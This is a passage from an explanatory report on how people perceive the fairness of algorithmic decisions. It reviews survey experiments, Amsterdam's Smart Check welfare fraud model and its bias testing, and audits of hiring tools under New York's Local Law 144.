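None of the metrics so far deliberately favours a group that has suffered discrimination. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked 598 Americans about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interview, and 595 others about one that recommends defendants for bail. They told some participants that the algorithm favoured historically marginalised people over others with similar records (the "affirmative" version), some that it favoured the historically privileged ("discriminatory"), and some that it treated everyone equally ("fair"). They told the rest nothing about its priorities.

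They also tested whether mentioning past injustice would increase support for the affirmative version. Before reading about the algorithm, one group of participants read two paragraphs about continuing discrimination in hiring or bail, then rated how fair such decisions were. A second group only gave the rating, and a third did neither.

The paragraphs had no significant effect on how people rated any version for fairness, objectivity, trust or support. History may still matter to people, because the paragraphs were short and impersonal and did not name a group. The researchers think stories of personal experience might work better. In the hiring experiment, the people who read the paragraphs were also recruited a week later than the others, so that comparison was not fully randomised.

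People of all political views liked the equal treatment version, and most disliked the discriminatory version, which favoured the privileged. They disagreed about the affirmative version. In hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported it more. In bail decisions, participants who were not white rated it fairer than white participants did. On average, participants rated it better than the discriminatory version in hiring, but no better in bail decisions.

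Lima and colleagues trace the disagreement to different beliefs about who is marginalised. Liberals, for example, were more likely to name racial minorities, and in the bail experiment white participants were less likely to do so. Two people could therefore agree that a system should help marginalised groups but disagree about which groups are marginalised. But the researchers asked about this after participants had rated the algorithm, so some may have chosen groups that fitted the rating they had just given.

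### Why the answers differ

The experiments differ in what participants saw and in who took part.

| Experiment | Participants | What they saw | Were true outcomes visible? | Decision at stake | What did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxena and colleagues | 200 and 1,800 online workers | Two repayment rates | No, only past rates | A loan | Division in proportion to repayment |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 100 online workers per scenario | Ten people and two sets of predictions | Yes, for each person | Sentencing or cancer treatment | Demographic parity |
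| Harrison and colleagues | 502 online workers | Bar charts of group rates | Only through the rates | Bail | Equal false positive rates over equal accuracy |
| Tong and colleagues | 85 people, mostly from technical and student networks | Accuracy for each group | Only through the accuracies | Cancer detection | Preserving a gap, if participants saw one |
| Kandul and colleagues | 109 science and engineering students | Tables of predictions and outcomes | Yes, as group totals | Job coaching | Accuracy without guidance, equality of opportunity with it |
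| Lima and colleagues | 1,193 people online | Descriptions of whom the algorithm favours | No | A job interview or bail | Equal treatment |
| Bosri and colleagues | Some of 777 people online | Descriptions of bias and accuracy | No | Mortgage, insurance, job or prison sentence | Accuracy over equality |

The sharpest conflict, over demographic parity, is between two experiments that both used Mechanical Turk and concerned criminal justice, so the platform and general subject are unlikely to explain it. The way the experiments displayed information is a more likely explanation, as Harrison and colleagues also suggest. Their bar charts showed participants the false positive rates, whereas most of Srivastava and colleagues' participants would have had to work out error rates from ten small pictures. Also, only Harrison and colleagues let people choose between demographic parity and equal false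 positive rates.

The wording of the questions may also have contributed. Srivastava and colleagues asked which algorithm was more discriminatory, while Harrison and colleagues asked which model people would prefer a city to use. Among Harrison and colleagues' participants, 39 per cent judged that at least one model had little or no bias but was not fair, or only somewhat fair. Some objected that a model made too many mistakes about everybody. Someone with that objection might call an algorithm that flags groups unequally discriminatory and still want the city to use it because it wrongly detains fewer people.

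Accuracy and the apparent cause of a gap explain more of the differences. The same person could consistently favour equality when it doesn't reduce accuracy, as in Srivastava and colleagues' main experiment, and refuse to make results worse for everyone, as in Bosri and colleagues'. That person could also want equal accuracy by default but accept a gap that seems to come from the difficulty of the task.

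The effect of participants' backgrounds is less clear. Srivastava and colleagues found no significant variation by gender, race, education or politics, but 74 per cent of their participants were liberal, so they had few conservatives to compare. Lima and colleagues found political and racial divisions, but they asked about openly favouring a group, which is more contentious. Technical training might explain why Kandul and colleagues' baseline students chose accuracy most often. To find out, researchers would have to give the same task to people with and without that training.

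Differences in stakes are a weaker explanation because the scenarios also differ in many other ways. Srivastava and colleagues' short survey comes closest to testing this explanation directly because it kept the accuracy figures the same and changed only the prediction and its consequences. In all these experiments, participants had no bail, loan or treatment of their own at stake.

If the welfare office surveyed residents, it could therefore influence the result without lying. Showing how many people the model flags in each group might produce a majority for demographic parity. Showing how many honest people wait for their money might produce a majority for equal false positive rates. If the office explained that applications from group A contain more mistakes, more people might accept the difference. The office could reduce this influence by giving residents all three pieces of information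 and asking the question in several ways, but residents might then disagree with one another. In nine of the twelve versions of Harrison and colleagues' comparisons, neither model had a significant lead, and at least 24 per cent of participants favoured each model.

The vignettes in these experiments, which are short invented cases, also give people information they would rarely have in life. Srivastava and colleagues' participants could see who really reoffended. The cleaner knows that her own application was sound, but not how many other honest people the model flagged or whether they belong to her group. A vignette can't show how she would judge the office after six weeks without pay, with only its letter to go on. It also can't show whether she would still favour the same metric after talking to other applicants, or whether the office ought to adopt the metric she chose.

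## Experiments on who decides, who wins and what is explained

The cleaner might have judged the welfare office's fairness differently if a caseworker rather than a computer had stopped her payment, if the model had flagged an equally honest neighbour from her group instead, or if her letter had given a full explanation. None of these changes would alter the office's fairness metrics. To measure effects on people's judgements, researchers vary who makes a decision, who gains from it or what people learn about it, then ask participants to rate its fairness.

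### Human and machine decision-makers

In *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2026) averaged 365 results from 53 studies with 24,578 participants. The studies compared reactions to algorithms and to people making personnel decisions, such as whom to hire or promote. In most of them, all participants read about the same decision, but some were told that an algorithm had made it and others that a person had.

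Moritz (2025) reports the average effects as correlations in *Four essays on reactions to algorithmic decision-making and their boundary conditions*. A negative correlation means people reacted worse to the algorithm.

| Reaction | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All reactions together | −0.13 | −0.16 to −0.09 |
| Overall fairness | −0.13 | −0.21 to −0.05 |
| Procedural fairness | −0.14 | −0.20 to −0.07 |
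| Interactional fairness (interpersonal and informational) | −0.21 | −0.32 to −0.11 |
| Trust | −0.20 | −0.31 to −0.09 |
| Attractiveness of the employer | −0.16 | −0.22 to −0.11 |

These effects are fairly small. With two groups of equal size, a correlation r corresponds to a difference of 2r / √(1 − r²) standard deviations, so −0.13 is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who read about a human decision-maker would give a higher rating than a random person who read about an algorithm about 57 times out of 100. For interactional fairness the figure would be 62, which fits the complaints about dignity that Binns and colleagues heard in their interviews.

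The effect varies a great deal. Moritz estimates that the true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.19 within studies and 0.13 between them, or about 0.23 overall. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of them favour the algorithm, so disagreement between individual experiments is unsurprising.

Some of this variation depends on whether the algorithm replaces a person. The average correlation was −0.16 when the algorithm decided alone. When it assisted a person, the correlation was −0.04, which was not significantly different from zero. But reactions to the employer, such as willingness to apply for the job, were about as negative when the algorithm assisted (−0.16) as when it decided (−0.13). Personnel staff seemed to mind algorithms less than applicants did, but the difference was not significant.

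In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) looked more closely at how much human involvement a decision needs. They asked 1,598 American Mechanical Turk workers about school admissions, refugee placement and police searches for weapons. Each worker read about one kind of procedure in all three settings and rated its fairness and accuracy from 1 to 7, without learning how any case turned out.

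| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An official who uses an algorithm and always does a separate analysis | 5.20 | 5.2 |
| An official without an algorithm | 4.89 | 4.9 |
| An official who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.0 |
| An algorithm that nobody can override | 4.64 | 4.8 |

All four averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so even pure automation did not strike most workers as clearly unfair. Expected accuracy explains much of the top-rated procedure's lead. Once the researchers adjusted for it, the advantage over an unaided official was only marginally significant. But the adjustment hardly changed the penalty for pure automation. The workers apparently liked the combination because they expected fewer mistakes, but had some other reason for disliking an algorithm that nobody can override.

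The workers thought an official who usually follows the algorithm was about as fair as one who works without it. This result is favorable to the welfare office, where staff stop payments based on the score. But the workers knew how large a part the official played. If the cleaner's letter said only that a member of staff had made the decision, she could not tell whether her case was handled this way or in the way people rated highest.

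The qualities people expect of the official may matter too. Several of the 21 hosts who discussed illegal holiday rentals with Yurrita and colleagues wanted a polite and considerate civil servant, and one asked for "someone that can understand what I'm afraid of". In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) used the interviews to prepare for an experiment with 223 other people. Participants read that a city's AI system looked for suspicious rentals. In some versions the system also made the decision, and in others a civil servant did.

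Participants thought the decision-maker had more ability, benevolence (roughly, goodwill) and integrity when a civil servant had the last word. They also rated fairness about 1.25 points higher on a seven-point scale. Perceived ability and integrity seemed to explain the higher fairness ratings, while perceived benevolence made no separate difference. Even with a civil servant, the average benevolence rating was −0.5 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.7 for full automation. Yurrita and colleagues suspect that people expect little goodwill from an authority they cannot avoid.

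Two earlier experiments found no benefit from adding a person. In those, the person mainly supervised the algorithm, whereas this civil servant assessed each flag and then decided. The experiment did not vary the civil servant's manner or experience, so the welfare office cannot use it to decide whether to look for kinder caseworkers or more competent ones.

*For me or against me* reports six experiments with 2,794 participants. When a decision was unfavourable, people thought AI was fairer than a human and reacted less negatively to the AI's decision. They saw AI as unemotional, which may make a refusal seem less personal. The effect of who decides may therefore depend on whether the outcome is favourable.

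### Winning and losing

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, compared the effect of a personal loss with that of bias against groups. They told Mechanical Turk workers that an experimental algorithm would use their work history to decide whether they earned a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker submitted an ID and was told that they had passed or failed, but the researchers had picked the result at random.

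Before getting the result, every worker saw a table of the algorithm's error rates. In the unbiased version, the rate was about 6 per cent for every group. In the biased version, it was 2.6 per cent for men and 10.7 per cent for women, with similar gaps by race and age. Among the 579 workers analysed, failing lowered perceived fairness by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and bias lowered it by 0.40. This comparison depends on how much bias the researchers chose to show, and a wider gap in error rates might have had a larger effect.

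Self-interest probably explains part of the result, but some workers who failed may have reasonably concluded that the algorithm makes mistakes. Nearly three-quarters of workers expected to pass, and for somebody confident in her work, a failure is evidence of such mistakes. One of the fairness questions was directly about mistakes. This reasoning cannot explain the whole result, because workers who expected to fail also rated the algorithm as fairer if they passed.

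The same unequal error rates lowered the workers' ratings much more when an outside company had developed the algorithm than when the organisation's own staff had.

Ochmann, Michels and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived algorithmic fairness*, measured how winning affected all four dimensions of fairness. They invited 801 people in Britain who took paid surveys on the website Prolific to join a pool of well-paid research participants, run by a fictitious company that they presented as real. They told some applicants that an employee would assess them and others that an algorithm would, and accepted or rejected applicants at random.

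Among applicants supposedly assessed by an employee, acceptance raised ratings of distributive fairness by 3.3 points on a seven-point scale, procedural fairness by 1.3, interpersonal fairness by 1.1 and informational fairness by 0.9. The effects were similar among those supposedly assessed by an algorithm. Accepted and rejected applicants had gone through the same procedure with the same information, so their ratings of both should have matched if people could judge these separately from the result. Ratings did not differ significantly between the employee and the algorithm on any of the four dimensions.

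### A field experiment with real course topics

In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026) studied a decision that had real consequences for students. Over four semesters, lecturers at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt in Germany used an online tool to allocate topics for work such as presentations or projects. Students entered their preferences, and the same matching algorithm allocated the topics in every course.

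The researchers randomly assigned whole courses to one of four descriptions of the process. In two, the lecturer said that an AI would allocate the topics and that the lecturer would have no say. In the other two, the lecturer claimed to allocate them personally, and took a break of two or three minutes to make this believable. One version of each kind also included an assurance that the process was fair. Students heard this twice and read it again at the start of the survey.

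Of the 614 students who took part, the researchers kept 329, from 39 courses. Most of those they excluded had already been through the experiment in another course. These are the average fairness ratings, from 1 to 5:

| | AI supposedly decided | Lecturer supposedly decided |
|---|---|---|
| Students heard that the process was fair | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Students heard nothing about fairness | 3.66 | 3.77 |

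To find out whether such small differences meant anything, the researchers calculated Bayes factors:

Bayes factor = P(data, if there is an effect) / P(data, if there is no effect)

A Bayes factor well below 1 is evidence that there is no effect, which an ordinary significance test cannot provide. The Bayes factor was 0.19 for both the decision-maker and the assurance of fairness, so in each case the data were about five times as probable without an effect as with one. It was about 4.8 × 10⁴² for outcome favourability, which was measured by students' ratings of how favourable the allocation was for them personally. The pattern was the same for all four dimensions of fairness.

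A gap of the average size in the meta-analysis would be about a quarter of a point here. With only 39 courses, the experiment is better evidence against a large effect than against one of that size. Among students who heard nothing about fairness, average trust was 3.72 with the AI and 4.13 with the lecturer. Among those who heard the assurance, the two averages were almost equal, but the test of whether the assurance had closed the gap was inconclusive.

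The figure for favourability is very large, but the direction of causation is unclear. Students rated the favourability of their topic and the fairness of the process in the same survey, and resenting the process may have made a student like her topic less. Esch and colleagues describe the rating as a judgement made after the allocation, although they say in their title that favourability "determines" how students see it. Ochmann and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that winning causes higher ratings, because chance decided who won.

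### What an explanation adds

Starke and colleagues systematically reviewed the experimental literature in 2022 and found that transparency had mixed effects on perceived fairness. One reason may be that researchers use "transparency" for very different things, from a sentence in a letter to a diagram of a neural network.

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) compared several kinds of reasons given in official letters. They showed three invented decisions by public authorities to 4,250 people who matched the German population in age, gender and education. The decisions concerned an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a daycare place and admission to a master's course. Some letters carried an official's signature, while others stated that the decision was fully automated.

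The table shows how much each kind of reason raised fairness on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave only the decision.

| Reason in the letter | Signed by an official | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| The decision follows "the applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The rule, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The rule, and why it led to this result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

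Reasons about the individual case raised ratings the most, and they raised ratings of automated decisions more than ratings of human ones. People rated automated decisions almost 0.6 points lower than human ones when they received no reasons, but only about 0.2 points lower when they received individual reasons.

The reason can be simple. In the most effective daycare letter, the authority explained that the centres the mother had chosen had no free places. People preferred this to being told that she might have received an offer if she had considered centres further away. They may have heard some blame in the second version, though the experiment did not test this.

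Less encouragingly, the phrase "the applicable regulations" had nearly half the effect of a full individual reason in signed letters and about a quarter in automated ones. An applicant learns nothing from this phrase, since every official decision is supposed to follow the regulations.

Ochmann and colleagues gave some of their applicants a general description of the algorithm, saying that it would review their demographic details and mindset and use data on earlier successful applicants to assess their fit. This raised informational fairness by 0.48 points but had no significant effect on procedural or distributive fairness.

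For other applicants, the algorithm appeared as "Emily", with a woman's face and a chat full of greetings, typing errors and emojis. Among people who were then rejected, this persona raised ratings of interpersonal fairness by 0.84 points. It also raised ratings of informational fairness by 0.36 points, three-quarters of the effect of the explanation, although the chat did not explain how the algorithm reached its decision. The explanation itself was false, because the researchers had made the decisions at random, but applicants could judge only whether it seemed truthful.

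Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, tested how much people want to know. They took 929 people in Germany through four simulated allocations: work tasks, working-time models, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. In two of them, the supposed AI gave participants what they had asked for. One group saw no explanation, another saw a short list of the factors that counted, and a third saw a technical description with a diagram of a neural network and a table of everyone's preferences.

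The researchers found strong evidence that the amount of explanation made no difference on average to procedural fairness, distributive fairness or trust. They had expected the short list to do best because it would inform people without overwhelming them. A favourable outcome again had by far the largest effect. People also rated the AI higher when they considered the task mechanical rather than human, but they disagreed widely about which tasks were mechanical. The effect of transparency depended partly on this view of the task, so the overall result may hide differences between situations.

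These findings are more compatible than they look. In both the German simulation and Ochmann and colleagues' experiment, describing how an algorithm works in general did not improve perceived procedural or distributive fairness. Ochmann and colleagues' explanation improved only informational fairness, which the simulation did not measure. In Henning and Langenbach's study, the letters that worked best explained one person's result. Stating a general rule also raised ratings, which fits less well, but the rule may have helped because the letter would otherwise have contained only the decision.

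### Whether explanations help people notice unfairness

Higher ratings are good news only if the system deserves them. An explanation that helps people judge should widen the difference between their ratings of a fair system and an unfair one. If F is the average fairness rating, the improvement is:

(F for fair system − F for unfair system, with explanation) − (F for fair system − F for unfair system, without explanation)

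If an explanation raises the ratings of a fair system and an unfair one by a point each, it makes people happier but no better at telling the two apart. Most of these experiments cannot measure whether explanations help people do this, because the researchers never varied whether the system was fair. Henning and Langenbach, for example, did not include a letter with an irrelevant or mistaken reason. Their finding that an empty phrase raises ratings suggests that people do not examine reasons very closely, at least when the decision concerns somebody else.

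Wang and colleagues come closest to such a test because they varied both bias and openness. They told some workers that the organisation published the algorithm's features, optimisation process and accuracy benchmarks online, and told the others that it published nothing. Ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups overall, but the gap between ratings of the unbiased and biased algorithms was 0.49 points wider among workers who were told the organisation was open. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.93.

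The workers learned of the bias from the table of error rates, which all of them saw, and the researchers had quizzed them to make sure they had read the description. None of them saw the material that the organisation claimed to publish, so openness did not help them detect the bias. The claim of openness did make them judge the bias more harshly, perhaps because the organisation seemed to know about the problem and use the algorithm anyway.

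In *For me or against me*, reminders that AI can be biased also reduced AI's advantage over a human decision-maker. But a general warning lowers trust in good systems as well as bad ones, whereas a table of error rates is specific to one algorithm.

None of these experiments gave people a reason they could check against facts about their own lives, as the cleaner could if her letter named the employment record.

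### Imagined and real decisions

The experiments differ in what participants thought was at stake for them.

| Experiment | What participants faced | Human or machine | Good or bad result | Explanation or assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Invented public decisions | Pure automation rated lowest | Not shown | Not tested |
| Henning and Langenbach | Invented letters to other people | Human rated higher | Not varied | Raised ratings, even when empty |
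| Yurrita and colleagues | An invented city policy | Civil servant rated higher | Not varied | Not tested |
| Esch and colleagues, simulation | Simulated allocations to themselves | Not tested | Very large effect | No average effect |
| Wang and colleagues | A supposed test for a qualification | Staff review made no difference | Large effect | No overall effect |
| Ochmann and colleagues | An application they thought was real | No difference | Large effect on all four dimensions | Raised informational fairness only |
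| Esch and colleagues, field experiment | Real course topics | No difference | Strong association | No effect |

Human involvement had no detectable effect on perceived fairness in the three experiments where people thought a real decision about them was under way. It did have an effect in the three that compared humans and machines in invented cases. One plausible explanation is that people reading an invented case have little to go on except the description of the procedure, while people who have just won or lost are more concerned with the outcome.

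But the invented cases also had higher stakes. They involved police searches, refugees and accusations of illegal renting, whereas the decisions that people believed were real concerned paid surveys and university courses. People may care more about human judgement when a decision could seriously disrupt someone's life. Assigning topics to students also suited automation, because the algorithm only had to match preferences that the students had entered themselves.

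The meta-analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations. Moritz found an average correlation of −0.14 for decisions with high personal impact and −0.09 for those with low impact, but the difference was not significant. Only three of the 53 studies were field experiments, so high personal impact usually meant that participants imagined being the applicant or employee.

None of the seven experiments in the table combined a serious decision with real consequences. Researchers could not ethically stop people's benefits at random to find out how they felt about it. But the welfare office could randomly vary the letters it already sends to flagged applicants, so that some name the employment record and others give only a general reason. It could then ask applicants how fair they thought the decision was and count how many found and corrected a mistake.

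## Fairness metrics in deployed systems

An organisation that adopts a fairness metric has to apply it to real people, whereas participants in an experiment only have to choose one. The organisation's system may fail to meet the metric, or it may meet the metric while people object to something the metric doesn't measure. Many organisations never find out whether either has happened, because nobody requires them to measure anything.

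Amsterdam's welfare department measured fairness and let outsiders check. European data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the investigative newsroom therefore wrote its own tests, which city officials ran on the real data before giving the journalists the totals.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every application for income support and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit applicants' homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworkers' first screening.

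Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find more faulty applications. It estimated that the model could save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that people who receive too much assistance can end up in debt because they have to pay it back.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and the developers also tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third, from another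 department, made the final decision.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. Investigators had labelled each case as "investigation-worthy" or not, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. More than half the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice.

### Which mistakes to share equally

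The city decided to equalise the false positive share across groups, meaning the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden that groups should bear equally. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it mainly measured the predictions' efficiency.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model:

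| Measure | Formula | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |

By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 per cent more often than Dutch applicants. Among applicants whose applications did not warrant investigation, the difference was 70 per cent. The city's measure makes the gap look smaller because it divides the number of wrongly flagged applicants by all applicants in the group, including those whose applications did warrant investigation. The table implies that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent of Dutch ones warranted investigation, so a smaller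 share of the non-Dutch group could be wrongly flagged.

Meeting the city's target would therefore not have given honest applicants in the two groups the same chance of being wrongly flagged. If the false positive share had been 13.7 per cent in both groups and the base rates had stayed the same, the false positive rate would still have been 34 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 per cent for Dutch ones. That may be acceptable if the aim is to share a burden between communities, but an honest non-Dutch applicant has reason to prefer equal false positive rates.

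The false positive share is easier to calculate, though, because an authority only has to check the applications that the model flags. It would also have to check unflagged applications to calculate the false positive rate.

### The correction and the live pilot

The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers had the opposite biases and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

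To correct the model's bias, the developers reweighted its training data. Suppose 60 of 100 past cases about non-Western nationals were worth investigating. If each of those counts as 5/6 of a case and each of the other 40 counts as 1.25 cases, both kinds total 50, and the model no longer learns that this group's applications are more often faulty. The city shifted the weights for Western nationals the other way. Reweighting makes sense if past caseworkers had judged migrants too harshly. If the difference between the groups was real, the new scores would understate the risk for non-Western nationals and overstate it for Western nationals.

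On the earlier applications, the correction gave Western and non-Western nationals almost the same false positive share, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew. The false positive share equals the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate, and flags on non-Dutch applicants were already correct more often than flags on Dutch applicants. To lower the non-Dutch applicants' false positive share, the model had to flag fewer of them or make its flags on them even more accurate.

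Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed when base rates differ, but that claim is too strong for the measure the city chose. As with groups A and B earlier, an authority can flag equal shares of two groups, and its flags can be correct equally often in both. The false positive share is then equal too, but the authority misses a larger share of the faulty applications in the group with the higher base rate.

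The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The city says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports dates the live screening from June. This time the model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. The journalists also found that the model led to more investigations, although the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to be faulty than those the caseworkers had picked.

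The city's more favourable summary on openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. But if the model flagged more applications and a similar share of its flags were correct, it must have produced more false positives. The journalists' account is easier to trust on this point because they published their figures and the summary gives none. The comparison with caseworkers may still have been poor, since the journalists' own reports are inconsistent about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot.

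The city may have been right to call the bias analysis inconclusive. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of men and 12.2 per cent of women. The gap of 2.2 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.6, so chance could easily have produced it. The pilot was large enough to detect a doubling of the false positive share, but too small to establish much about a difference of a fifth.

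Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the cut-off, which was probably too low because the training data contained so many faulty cases. It found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The project manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city council agreed to the decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

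### An objection that no figure could answer

Welfare recipients' representatives had asked the city much earlier to stop. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 recipients, advocates and other residents, first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021. In March 2022, two months before the first bias results, it advised that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

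The council objected to year of birth as an input on grounds of discrimination, and the developers removed age and some other variables. Its other objections were to the project as a whole. It thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and that the city was using algorithms on residents without transparency or democratic control. City councillors later made a similar complaint because they heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

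These objections would have applied even if the reweighted model had kept its equal false positive shares in the pilot. Sharing needless investigations equally between groups does not justify the city screening everybody's data to find a few fraudulent applications. The same issue decided an earlier Dutch case. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports that in 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting possible welfare fraud, under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

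The council's distrust does not seem unusual among people who depend on benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* summarises research in which a hypothetical right of appeal increased recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also objected on technical grounds that a model corrected for nationality might still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postcodes, and that auditors would struggle to notice. Reweighting by nationality did worsen a similar disparity for full-time parents, whom the model was already more likely to flag wrongly. The city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

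### Compulsory audits in New York

Most authorities can provide less evidence of fairness testing than Amsterdam. Officials in Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that they had never run code to test whether their welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. The French benefits agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Rotterdam suspended its system after journalists tested it and found bias against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch.

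New York City tried to solve this problem by law. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test them every year. The employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The audit has to report an impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two:

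impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the group selected most often

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Auditing the Audits*. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50 and 40 per cent. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Under the federal four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city's Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it lets an employer publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

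The impact ratio is demographic parity expressed as a fraction. It is easy to calculate because it ignores how well the people selected do the job, but it can miss large disparities between groups. When a tool gives scores, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median of all applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the impact ratio is 1, even when the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men.

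Small disparities can also compound. If women's impact ratio is 0.9 at each of three successive stages of recruitment, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73, which fails it. Audits under the New York law test one tool at a time, whereas *Applied and Filtered* reports an audit that traced disparities across the whole recruitment process, using five years of decisions by a public employment agency.

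### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if they were looking for work. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5 per cent) and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

The 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said it did not. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law, has no such tool, or uses one and has decided that the law doesn't cover it. The study calls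 this "null compliance".

Employers also have a reason to withhold low ratios, which could help someone sue them under other laws. Only nine of the 386 ratios the study collected were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

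Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53 per cent had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two results differ less than they seem to, because one audit report contains many ratios. If each ratio had a 9-in-386 chance of being low, independently of the others, a report with 30 ratios would have about an even chance of containing at least one low ratio. The ratios are not independent, but an auditor who makes many comparisons should still expect a few low ones by chance. All the low ratios in the larger collection involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

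Missing data make the ratios less certain still. In 83 per cent of the audits, the tool had evaluated people whose race or sex the auditor did not know. Let s be the number of people selected from a group of n known applicants, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between:

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

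In the example above, if the sex of 20 applicants were unknown, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 33 to 50 per cent, and their impact ratio from 0.67 to 1. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share was 28 per cent, which is probably more realistic.

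Some audits barely reflected how employers had used the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too few past decisions, and in some audits this data included scores from a random number generator. The law also lets them pool records from several employers. Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others seemed to include results from the same analyses, so applicants could not tell how the tool had treated people who applied to a particular company.

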